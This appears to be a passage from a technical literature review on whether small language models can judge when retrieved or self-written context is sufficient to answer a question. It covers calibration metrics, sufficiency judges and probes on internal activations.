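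In the procedure, the model can write several sentences of notes and sees the question as it writes them, whereas this experiment added one sentence written without seeing the question. The model can therefore explain the point that needs explaining, but it can also commit itself to a wrong answer, as in the quick-boil draft. Both the benefit and the harm could be greater than in the experiment. The study also used only multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and it left out models that reason at length before they answer.

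### Whether small models use a good passage

If a small model gains little from its own notes, either the notes are poor or the model is bad at using text. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, argues that small models are bad at using text. Pandey gave models a passage that contained the answer, so any wrong answer should come from a failure to use the passage.

Each model first answered 1,000 questions without any passages. A question counted as known to that model if it answered correctly, and as unknown otherwise. A search through 500,000 short Wikipedia passages then found one containing the answer for 756 of the questions, and the main results cover these. When given such a passage, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered only 14.6% of its unknown questions, the 3B model 12.8% and the 1.5B model 10.0%. Adding the passages also made the models miss 42% (7B), 46%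 (3B) and 57% (1.5B) of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers, which would otherwise mean that the procedure is close to hopeless for small models. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, so the article that properly answers a given question was usually missing. Yet for 75.6% of questions, some passage contained the answer, so many of those passages must have contained it by coincidence. For example, one question asks which country the Jutland peninsula is in, and a passage about Danish football could contain "Denmark" without helping. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental, and found that removing the 15% of passages with the lowest scores barely changed the results. But the share of coincidental matches was probably much higher than 15%.

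This means some of the failures may have been reasonable responses. In 24% of its failures, the 7B model hedged or declined to answer. These count as failures to use the passage, but declining was correct where the passage contained the right word only by chance. In another 61%, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage, as one would also expect from a sensible model given an irrelevant passage.

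The scoring was strict as well. Under exact match, a reply must match the reference answer apart from capitals, articles and punctuation. One model replied that builders constructed the Eiffel Tower between 1887 and 1889, and this counted as wrong because the expected answer was just "1889". Accepting such replies would raise the 7B model's 14.6% to about 21%. Strict matching can also exaggerate the losses, because a question counts as known only if the model's initial answer was an exact match. If a passage merely makes the model give the same answer in a full sentence, the answer counts as lost.

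The Qwen models ran in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits, which can reduce accuracy. Compression doesn't fully explain the decline, because an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B also got worse, from 24.0% without passages to between 16.5% and 17.5% with ordinary search results. That check didn't include passages selected to contain the answer, though, and the study has a single author.

Even with this scoring, the selected passages did more good than harm. Qwen2.5 7B had far more unknown questions than known ones, so its gains exceeded its losses by 4.2 points. Ordinary search results, which were mostly irrelevant, lowered its score by about 3 points.

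The harm from irrelevant text is the most believable result here, and it was hard to prevent. In a smaller trial, Pandey told the 3B model to use the passages only if they helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. The model scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% with the usual instruction and 19.5% with no passages.

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, August 2026) tests this much more cleanly, using 150 multiple-choice questions on Bangladeshi law, half in Bangla and half in English. Each question came with the section of the act that settles it and four other sections of the same act. Two legally trained reviewers checked every answer against its section, so the context certainly included the relevant text.

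They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, so the phrasing of its reply didn't matter. They also put the options in four different orders and required the right choice every time, so a model that always picked B would score zero. Guessing would succeed on 0.4% of questions.

Five of the six small models gained 14.7 to 19.3 points when they were given the law. Qwen3.5 4B went from 76.7% to 94.0%, and Qwen3.5 0.8B from 38.7% to 57.3%, while Llama 3.2 1B fell from 28.7% to 27.3%. When the researchers swapped the deciding section for another from the same act, the other five lost 8.0 to 15.3 points, so they had been using that section. Matching words between the law and the options doesn't explain the gain, since the five models still gained 12.0 to 22.8 points on the 92 questions where a wrong option shared more text with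 the law than the right one did.

The same study shows that the choice of scoring method can make results badly misleading. On one set of bar exam questions, Qwen3.5 2B scored 4.0% when the program accepted only the exact reply format, 33.2% when it searched the reply for an answer letter, and 51.0% when it read the letter probabilities. The strictest method missed most of the model's choices because the model followed the format only 5.8% of the time.

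The legal test might overstate small models' ability, because choosing among four options is easier than writing an answer. But the large gain that Zhang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B with human-picked passages came from ordinary questions that people had typed into Google, and half of Pandey's questions were of the same kind. Small models can probably use a relevant passage well, except perhaps the very smallest.

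Most of the problem seems to lie in the notes, because the models tested could use a helpful sentence but seldom wrote one. Yu and colleagues have the most direct evidence, since their self-explanations and teacher-explanations differ only in who wrote them. On MedQA, Gemma 3 4B gained 2.4 points from its own explanations and 9.3 from GPT-5.4-Mini's. Olmo 3 7B gained 2.4 and 7.0 points, respectively. Llama 3.2 3B lost 3.3 points with its own explanations and gained 2.0 with GPT-5.4-Mini's.

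### Hints written with the answer in view

A small model might write poor notes because it lacks the correct answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested this by supplying the correct answer. They had eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answer mathematics problems, logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and questions about whether a statement about sport was plausible. Whenever a model got a question wrong, they showed it its own reasoning, its wrong answer and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint of one to three sentences that would have led it to the correct answer without stating it. A filter rejected hints that revealed the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint attached.

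Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. This measure is generous because the models retried only the questions they had failed, so a bad hint could not make a correct answer wrong. Some of the gain also came from retrying. When the researchers replaced the hint with a note that the previous answer was wrong, accuracy still rose by an average of 2.45 points, across a somewhat smaller set of tests. The sports questions had only two possible answers, so telling a model that one was wrong revealed the other. Gemma 2 2B gained 10.7 points on those questions without any hint.

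Igitkhanian and Arakelyan treat their result as an upper bound because a model that can't write a useful hint when it has the answer is unlikely to write one without the answer. This is sensible, but 4.4 points may sound worse than it is, because it is a share of all questions, and a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points. The retried questions were also the ones each model found hardest, whereas the procedure writes notes for every question. And background text is unlikely to help when a model fails an arithmetic problem because of a calculation error.

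Still, when the researchers read the hints, they found that many were too general, contradicted themselves or had no real content. The two Qwen models built for mathematics often repeated tokens or kept writing the problem instead of commenting on it.

Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. In the long ones, models tended to repeat fragments of reasoning, copy formatting rules or make unrelated logical statements. This comparison uses one average for each model on each dataset, so length may not be the cause. A weak model on a hard dataset might both write long hints and answer incorrectly. The researchers therefore hand-picked 100 examples of similar difficulty and found that the long hints were still mostly noise, while short, specific ones led to correct answers.

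This somewhat supports asking for concise notes, but shortening a rambling hint wouldn't make it good. The model probably rambled because it hadn't found the mistake, and a shorter version still wouldn't explain it. Similarly, a small model that keeps adding to its notes may be doing so because it doesn't know what is missing.

Bad hints were also hard to recognise by their subject. The researchers extracted the most common keywords from the hints that worked and from those that failed, and the two lists were nearly the same, with phrases such as "total cost" and "basketball player" in both. Checking whether each hint was on topic would therefore have missed most of the bad ones.

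## How well models judge sufficiency when asked

If many of a small model's notes are unhelpful, the procedure depends on the model recognising and rejecting them. Researchers have measured how well models judge sufficiency, but they used supplied context, such as encyclopedia passages, patient records and clues in guessing games. Such text is usually true, so the model mainly has to notice what is missing, whereas a model judging its own notes must also notice what is false.

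### Ways to ask

The simplest way to ask a model whether a context is sufficient is with a yes-or-no question. *The RAT* (2026), a method for evaluating systems that retrieve documents, uses a typical prompt. It shows a model the question and the documents, asks whether the documents are sufficient, and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. A common variation has the model reason step by step before it answers. In both versions, the final answer is the same word whether the model gave "Yes" a probability of 51% or 99%.

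Another way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that a stated number is the only confidence signal available through a bare text interface. Anyone running a model locally can also read the token probabilities directly.

Li and colleagues read them by giving the model two possible replies, the letter A for "answer now" and the letter S for "seek more information". The model never writes a reply. The script takes the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives the two letters as its next token, and turns them into a confidence:

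c = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_S)).

If the score for A is one unit higher than the score for S, the confidence is 0.73. Computing the confidence takes a single pass through the model.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, instead have the model answer first, then measure how likely it is to agree that the information so far makes this answer the only correct one. The wording is meant to catch lucky guesses. Someone who hears "an inland, tropical city in Southeast Asia" might guess Bogor and be right, but many other cities fit.

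The last way is to ask what is missing. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) have a judge fill in a short form for each gap, naming an entity and the attribute that is missing. If the question is which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in, and a first search finds only that the director is Chris Columbus, the form would list "Chris Columbus" and "country of birth". Naming the gap lets the writer add the missing fact and lets a second model check whether it is really missing.

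### How to score a judge

Suppose a model rates its confidence in each of four drafts before answering from them. It then answers correctly from drafts 1 and 2 but wrongly from drafts 3 and 4. The table shows three invented judges.

| Judge | Draft 1 (right) | Draft 2 (right) | Draft 3 (wrong) | Draft 4 (wrong) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
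| Fence-sitter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here, because half the answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing a draft.

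The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the mixed judge it is (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.1²) / 4, or about 0.18.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right case gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mixed judge gives the right draft higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs.

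The optimist has the worst Brier score but would be the most useful judge for the procedure, as long as the script uses its numbers. A cut-off of 0.87 would keep the two good drafts and reject the others. If the optimist could answer only yes or no, it would presumably accept all four. Overconfidence is therefore easier to correct than bad ranking, although finding the right cut-off requires some test questions with known answers.

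### Verdicts that change between runs

A model can also give conflicting judgments of the same passage. Jain and Garimella asked a model several times whether a passage was enough to tell how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour. According to the passage, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run, the model judged the passage insufficient because it gave total earnings and not the tour's share. In another, it replied that the passage explicitly gave $43.1 million as the tour's earnings.

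The dataset labels the passage sufficient, but the first reply is arguably the better reading. As with the rail lines in Victoria, the prompt doesn't specify how much the reader may infer, so the model may apply a different standard each time.

Jain and Garimella found that disagreement rose sharply from one run to two, kept growing up to about four runs, and then levelled off, which is why their method uses five. They treat the initial rise as strong evidence that a single run is unreliable, but the later growth is more informative, because the initial rise is partly automatic when one run has nothing to disagree with.

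The method, identify-then-verify, works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B states what is missing from the passage, five times, with some randomness.
2. A small language-encoding model turns each statement into a vector, so that statements with similar meanings have similar vectors. The statement most similar on average to the others becomes the consensus. If the statements are too dissimilar, the method can default to "insufficient".
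3. GPT-4o checks whether the supposedly missing information is in the passage after all. If it is, the verdict is "sufficient", and otherwise "insufficient".

They compared this with two other ways of using a model as judge. In the first, they showed GPT-4o one example and asked it directly whether the context was sufficient. In the second, MIGRES, they told the model to either answer the question or reply "unanswerable" and summarise what was missing. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

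| Dataset | Asking directly | MIGRES | Identify-then-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (two linked facts) | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| MuSiQue-Full (two to four linked facts) | 59.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| BBC news questions | 63.9 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| Reddit questions | 59.5 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 69.5 |
| FaithEval | 78.1 | 69.0 | 57.6 |

MuSiQue-Full pairs answerable questions with near-identical unanswerable ones, so guessing would score about 50%. When asked directly whether the context was sufficient, GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, which is a bad sign for much smaller models. Asking the same question worked well on HotpotQA, where the researchers made contexts insufficient by removing whole supporting passages.

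The losses on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval, the benchmark with the rail question, happened because the verifier accepted inferences that those datasets don't allow. The stricter instruction described earlier reversed both losses and raised the SQuAD v2 score to 84.1%, slightly above both alternatives.

One example shows why asking a model to answer a question is a poor test of whether the passage it has is sufficient. The question is whether Hilton will expand its NoMad hotel brand abroad as quickly as it expanded two others, but the passage covers only Hilton's purchase of a majority interest in the company behind NoMad. MIGRES answered yes, citing Hilton's network of 6,100 hotels and naming executives who don't appear in the passage. The model had either drawn these details from its own knowledge or invented them. Identify-then-verify listed the missing facts, including how quickly Hilton had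 expanded the other two brands.

It isn't clear how much of this a small model could do alone. The 8B model only proposes gaps, and GPT-4o checks whether they are real. This check corrected up to 37% of the errors that remained after the consensus step, depending on the dataset. A fully local setup would have to use the small model as its own verifier, which the study didn't test.

### A judge with 3 billion parameters

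Li, Zou and colleagues trained a much smaller judge, Llama 3.2 3B. Their system searches Wikipedia for up to four rounds and keeps the sentences that seem relevant. After each round, the judge classifies the collected sentences as enough or not enough and, if they are not enough, outputs what to look for next. It was trained on collections of sentences from earlier runs, which GPT-4o-mini had labelled after being instructed to judge only what was in them.

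The trained judge erred mostly by rejecting sufficient context. On HotpotQA, 31.6% of its verdicts did this, while 6.4% accepted insufficient context. The 31.6% probably overstates its mistakes, because the researchers counted context as sufficient if the search had found every necessary article, but the judge received only the sentences kept from those articles. If the system had dropped the key sentence, rejecting the context was correct.

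Such caution is acceptable when rejecting the context only triggers another search. In the self-writing procedure, a rejection makes the model revise its own notes, which may already be good.

The judge was useful even without training, though training helped. The full system answered 43.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 39.2% with the untrained 3B model as judge and 27.5% with no judge. These figures don't isolate the effect of the yes-or-no verdict, because the judge also writes the next search query, and some or perhaps most of the gain may come from better searches. The figures do show that an untrained 3B model can often identify useful information to search for.

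### Confidence before the answer

Li and colleagues tested most directly whether a small model can predict its own success. They used the A-or-S prompt and scored the resulting confidence against the model's actual success rate, p*(x), estimated from ten sampled answers.

They tested each problem in several evidence states, each with a different selection of evidence. The medical problems are 200 emergency admissions and 209 exam cases. For these, each state adds different parts of the record, such as a scan or a laboratory result, to the patient's history. The other 280 problems are MuSiQue questions that need three supporting paragraphs. One asks whom the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator. One paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, another names Ali as the first convert, and the third states that he appointed Abu Musa Ashaari.

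A MuSiQue state contains none, some or all of the supporting paragraphs. Every state except the bare question has exactly three paragraphs, with related but unhelpful ones added where needed, so the model can't use the length of the context as a clue.

Training then adjusts a copy of the model so that its confidence c matches the measured success rate p̂. The loss for each state is

L = −p̂ ln c − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − c).

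If the model succeeded in seven of ten attempts, a confidence c of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.95 gives 0.93. The loss is lowest when c equals the success rate. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, p̂, of that rate, but the loss is linear in p̂, so the errors cancel out on average.

Li and colleagues also show why a calibrated confidence can still be useless for comparing contexts. For problem i with mᵢ states, let c̄ᵢ and p̄ᵢ be the average confidence and average success. Let δₛₜ be the change in confidence from state s to state t, minus the change in success. Then

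E[(c − p*)²] = E[(c̄ᵢ − p̄ᵢ)²] + E[(1 / 2mᵢ²) Σ δₛₜ²],

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of states and problems with more states count for more. The first term is the error about how hard each problem is overall. The second is the error about how much difference the evidence makes. The proof splits each problem's squared error into a squared average and a variance, and rewrites the variance as half the average squared difference between pairs.

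Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time without a key paragraph and 90% of the time with it, and its confidence is always 0.5. Its average confidence equals its average success rate, so the first term is zero and the second term, 0.16, is the entire error. Training reduces both terms, because the total squared error is at most half the gap between the average loss and its minimum.

The second term matters most for the procedure, which compares drafts for a single question. The difficulty of the question doesn't help determine which draft to keep.

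### Results before and after training

The table gives results for the two small models. "Rescaled" means Platt scaling, which fits two numbers that stretch and shift the untrained confidence to match success rates on training problems. Rescaling doesn't change how the cases are ordered by confidence.

| Model and method | Admissions: Brier | AUROC | Exam cases: Brier | AUROC | MuSiQue: Brier | AUROC |
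|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, stated number | 0.190 | 0.76 | 0.250 | 0.74 | 0.164 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained letters | 0.143 | 0.76 | 0.132 | 0.76 | 0.122 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, rescaled | 0.097 | 0.76 | 0.108 | 0.76 | 0.097 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 0.085 | 0.83 | 0.103 | 0.77 | 0.086 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained letters | 0.124 | 0.69 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.197 | 0.75 |
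| Qwen3.5-9B, rescaled | 0.110 | 0.69 | 0.134 | 0.75 | 0.099 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 0.098 | 0.82 | 0.107 | 0.82 | 0.078 | 0.83 |

The untrained 4B model does surprisingly well. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, it was more confident in the right one 76–78% of the time, without generating any text.

But AUROC pools all the problems, so a model can score well just by being less confident on hard ones. Li and colleagues therefore measured whether added evidence raised the model's confidence most where it raised success most. For the untrained 4B model, the correlation between the two changes was 0.31 on admissions, 0.45 on exam cases and 0.34 on MuSiQue. Training raised these to 0.46, 0.52 and 0.61. The untrained model's confidence therefore reflects how much the evidence helps to some extent, but less than its AUROC suggests.

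Rescaling accounts for most of the improvement in the Brier score. For the 4B model, it produced roughly 70–80% of the improvement that full training did. On exam cases, full training improved the score almost no further. Anyone with a few hundred questions and known answers could do the rescaling with few resources.

There is no universal correction to apply without such questions. Under the same prompt, the 9B model was overconfident on all three datasets. The 4B model was overconfident on exam cases and underconfident on the other two. In many cases, success did not rise steadily with confidence, and stretching and shifting the confidence scores can't fix that.

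Training doesn't fully carry over to new kinds of question either. Training the 9B model on admissions improved its ranking of exam cases, raising AUROC from 0.75 to 0.78, but it remained too confident. Training it on exam cases improved its ranking of admissions but made it too cautious, and its Brier score on admissions worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. The admissions task offers four possible diseases and the exam task allows any diagnosis, so their usual success rates differ. Switching to self-written notes would probably be a bigger change than switching between these tasks.

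The variety of evidence in training also matters. The 9B model did worse on every measure when it was trained only on complete evidence, even with the same number of training steps. It had learned which problems were hard, but its training included no examples of missing evidence.

### Relevant evidence and decisive evidence

Before training, the model's confidence rises with every relevant paragraph, which is its main fault. In MuSiQue questions like the one about the arbitrator, each fact leads to the next, and the model almost never succeeds without the last one. With only the first two paragraphs, it succeeded 6% of the time, but its confidence before training was 0.71. A script that accepted anything above 0.5 would have stopped there. Training lowered that confidence to 0.16.

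The number of relevant paragraphs isn't a good guide to success. Li and colleagues compared states containing two of the three supporting paragraphs. Success was high only when the pair included the last paragraph, but untrained confidence was similar for all the pairs. Trained confidence was low for the pair without the last paragraph and higher for the others.

In one case, the question is when the people who first brought slaves to New York came to the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. Two paragraphs establish that the people were the Dutch and the country is New Zealand. With only these paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B failed in all ten attempts, but its untrained confidence was 0.98. Adding the paragraph with the date raised success to three in ten and lowered the confidence to 0.96. On the question about Alaska's favoured party, adding the deciding paragraph lowered the untrained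 confidence from 0.50 to 0.11, although success rose from zero to two in ten.

The newborn boy with a blocked bowel, whose diagnosis is Hirschsprung's disease, shows the same fault in medicine.

| Evidence | Success in ten attempts | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

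The untrained model's confidence was already close to 1 with only the history, so it gave no reason to request the biopsy that settles the diagnosis. The trained model's confidence changed when the biopsy was added but hardly at all when the X-ray was. Its confidence from the history alone was still too high, at 0.50, because it succeeded in only two of ten attempts.

These results seem to conflict with a finding by Zhang, Yang and colleagues that untrained models respond to information, not just to extra text. Their models played guessing games in which each turn added a clue about an object or a city. The researchers replaced some clues with an empty exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes". In the object game, a real clue raised the sufficiency confidence of Qwen2.5 7B from 47% to 68%, while an empty one lowered it to 39%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a real clue raised it from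 52% to 67%, and an empty one lowered it to 49%.

The two findings are compatible because the empty exchanges had nothing to do with the answer, whereas the first two MuSiQue paragraphs are steps towards it. A small model can probably tell that padding adds nothing, but has trouble telling whether relevant context is enough. Its own notes will seldom be pure padding and are more likely to resemble the one-sentence egg draft, which helps but may be incomplete.

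Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found that this confidence depends heavily on layout. When they combined the clues from the object game into a single summary, Qwen2.5 7B's confidence fell from 63% to 13%. Accuracy across the models hardly changed, so the summaries probably lost little information. A cut-off chosen for one layout may therefore fail badly with another.

### Why stated percentages do worse

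Reading letter probabilities takes slightly more programming than asking for a number, but is worth it. Qwen3.5-4B's stated numbers had a worse Brier score than its untrained letter probabilities on all three of Li and colleagues' datasets. Ranking medical cases by the stated numbers worked about as well, but on MuSiQue their AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.78 for the letter probabilities.

The confidence levels that models state are usually far too high. In the object game, Llama 3.1 8B typically stated about 90% confidence in its guesses, but about 25% of them were right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt only asks for a percentage, whether or not they are correct. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 60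 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same questions. Those two studies measured confidence in answers rather than judgments of sufficiency, but a model that states 95% confidence in almost everything is unlikely to be better at telling sufficient context from insufficient context.

Rescaling can turn 95% into 40%, but it does little to help rank cases if nearly all of them get the same number. One possible reason they do is that models encode the likelihood of being right separately from the number they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two lie in almost unrelated directions in a model's internal activations.

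Sampling is an alternative that takes more compute. The script has the model answer perhaps 20 times and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy as clues accumulated in the object game. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 18 points with sampling, 41 with the sufficiency question and 68 with stated numbers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was smaller with the sufficiency question (37 points) than with sampling (45 points). Sampling also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, such as the one in the quick-boil draft.

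### Recognising a problem and acting on it

A model may notice a problem with a question when asked directly, but ignore it when answering. Su and Cardie (2026) tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* by giving ten models 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because the answer differs for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. In one test the models said whether each question was ambiguous, and in another they answered it.

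Most of the models labelled 55–80% of the ambiguous questions correctly but almost never asked for clarification when answering. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, labelled 68.0% correctly and asked a clarifying question for 0.3%.

The title overstates the models' ability, especially the small one's. Qwen2.5 7B also labelled 63.3% of the unambiguous questions as ambiguous, so its apparent recognition of ambiguity is mostly a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, was 52%, barely better than chance. Even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged only 62%.

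A model's failure to act on its own verdict should matter less in this procedure, because a script carries out the verdict. If the model replies that its notes are insufficient, the script asks for a revision, even if the model would not have revised them by itself. But the script also acts on every wrong verdict.

Supplying passages made several models more likely to treat a question as clear. Qwen2.5 14B correctly flagged 69.7% of ambiguous questions without passages and 56.0% with them, while its accuracy on unambiguous questions rose from 31.8% to 60.7%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models took the presence of supporting text as a cue that the question was answerable. The 7B model didn't show this shift, and ambiguity differs from sufficiency. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that any plausible draft could make a model more likely to judge its context sufficient.

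### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Explicit instructions can make small models more careful, as Mohammadi's pilot showed for questions that the context only partly covered. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compared several such instructions on small models, using the same questions and contexts for each. One prompt only told the model to answer from the context. A second also told it to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and a third had it reason step by step about sufficiency before deciding.

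According to Mohammadi's summary of the results, explicitly telling a model to abstain works when evidence is missing but fails when the evidence is misleading. This instruction could therefore help with the one-sentence egg draft, which leaves something out, but probably not with the quick-boil draft.

The same study also ran the model a second time without any passages and compared the two answers. This comparison was only a diagnostic in the study, but it needs no outside information, so a local script could make it too. If the model answers without notes that the egg takes longer in the mountains, and gives the opposite answer after reading the quick-boil draft, the script can detect that the notes changed the answer but not which answer is right.

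## Signs of sufficiency in a model's internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing the next token, can indicate the right answer even when its reply is wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered yes every time, so its replies did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time.

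A classifier of this kind is called a probe. If a small model accepts every draft but its activations differ between good and bad ones, the script could use a probe instead of asking the model for a verdict. Anyone running an open model locally can read its activations.

### How a probe works

1. Collect a few hundred or more prompts, each with a question and a context, and label each context as sufficient or insufficient.
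2. Run every prompt through the model once, without generating a reply. At each layer, save the activations at the last token of the prompt, typically a vector h of a few thousand numbers. The last token is a good place to look because the model can draw on everything before it and is about to start its reply.
3. For each layer, train a logistic regression on the saved vectors. It learns a vector of weights w and a constant b, and estimates the probability that the context is sufficient as p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).
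4. Keep the layer whose classifier does best on a separate set of validation questions.
5. Measure its accuracy on a third set of questions.

Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights, and running it adds almost no computation, since the model has to read the prompt anyway. But the probe learns from hundreds of examples labeled with the right verdict, which the model never had. The probe's accuracy therefore shows what a trained classifier can extract from the activations, and the model itself may be unable to use the same information.

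### Sixteen models and invented facts

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained probes on 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. They took 2,391 questions from three datasets, each with a passage that answers it, and replaced the names in the passages with invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each question has three versions, with five passages in each:

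- Sufficient: the passage with the answer, plus four passages that share words with the question but don't answer it.
- Insufficient: five passages that don't answer it.
- Conflicting: the passage with the answer, a copy with a different invented answer, and three passages that don't answer it.

The probe classified each version as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. For comparison, the researchers used four prompts that told the model to answer from the passages, or else to refuse or report a conflict. A model that always answers scores 0.33, because a third of the cases are sufficient. The table shows some of the models. "False acceptance" is the share of insufficient and conflicting cases that the probe labelled sufficient.

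| Model | Best of four prompts | Probe | Probe's false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny 90M | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| OLMo-2 1B Instruct | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

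For ten of the 16 models, none of the four prompts scored above 0.36, while the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.91. The best layer was usually near the middle of the model.

Huq and colleagues found that, when prompted for a verdict, small models and models without instruction training tended to answer regardless of what the passages contained. Larger models that followed the instructions refused too often. OLMo-3.1 32B recognised 97% of the insufficient cases but only 41% of the sufficient ones, averaged over the four prompts.

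They argue that better prompts alone can't fix either failure. Their results for Qwen3 4B count against this, since its accuracy was 0.59 with one prompt and 0.80 with two others.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong formats

The prompted scores probably understate what the models can report. A program searched each reply for a refusal or conflict phrase, so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words could count as having answered. Five of the 16 models were base models, which haven't been through instruction training. One of them, Qwen3.5 9B, has the largest gap in the table. With the best prompt, gpt-oss-20b, the only model that reasoned before replying, did as well as its probe.

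Older results also show how much depends on the prompt. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models passages that did or didn't contain the answer to a question. They used the F1 score to measure how well the models, and probes on their activations, spotted unanswerable questions. F1 is high only if a method catches most of these questions and raises few false alarms. On questions that people had typed into Google, Flan-T5 11B scored 5.7 out of 100 and its probe scored 86.1. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the model's score rose to 85.6 and the probe's hardly changed. But on MuSiQue, a large gap remained even with the hint, with OPT-IML 30B scoring 54.1 and its probe 84.9.

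Villuri and colleagues traced the failure of their 0.6B model to its cut-off. The raw score for "yes" was always higher than the score for "no", but the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions. Ranking conclusions by this difference gave an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the probe. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, as did adding four worked examples to the prompt. Letting the model reason at length raised it to 90%, about the same as the probe's. For Qwen3-4B, the probe ranked conclusions barely better than the raw scores did (AUROC 0.99 and 0.98).

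A script that reads token probabilities may therefore get most of the benefit of a probe with less work. It is uncertain whether this holds for sufficiency, because Villuri and colleagues tested logic, and Huq and colleagues compared their probes with written replies, not token probabilities.

*Knowing When to Stop* also compares probes with written verdicts on sufficiency. The model receives a document 10% at a time, and after each step the probe predicts whether the part with the answer has appeared. The F1 scores below are for recognising sufficient text.

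| Model | Yes-or-no prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.6 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 91.1 |

About half of the partial documents were sufficient, so replying "yes" every time would score about 67. The 1B model's own judgments scored lower than that, and the 8B model's scored only slightly higher. These errors also affected the answers. The 1B model answered 14.2% of questions correctly with the full documents, 13.9% when the probe was used to decide when to stop reading, and 8.9% when the model's own judgments were used.

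### What else a probe can pick up

A probe uses any difference between the groups it separates, including side effects of how researchers built the dataset. In *Knowing When to Stop*, for instance, later steps are more likely to be sufficient. If the answers are spread evenly through the documents, a rule that accepts any text past the halfway point would score about 75 without using the content.

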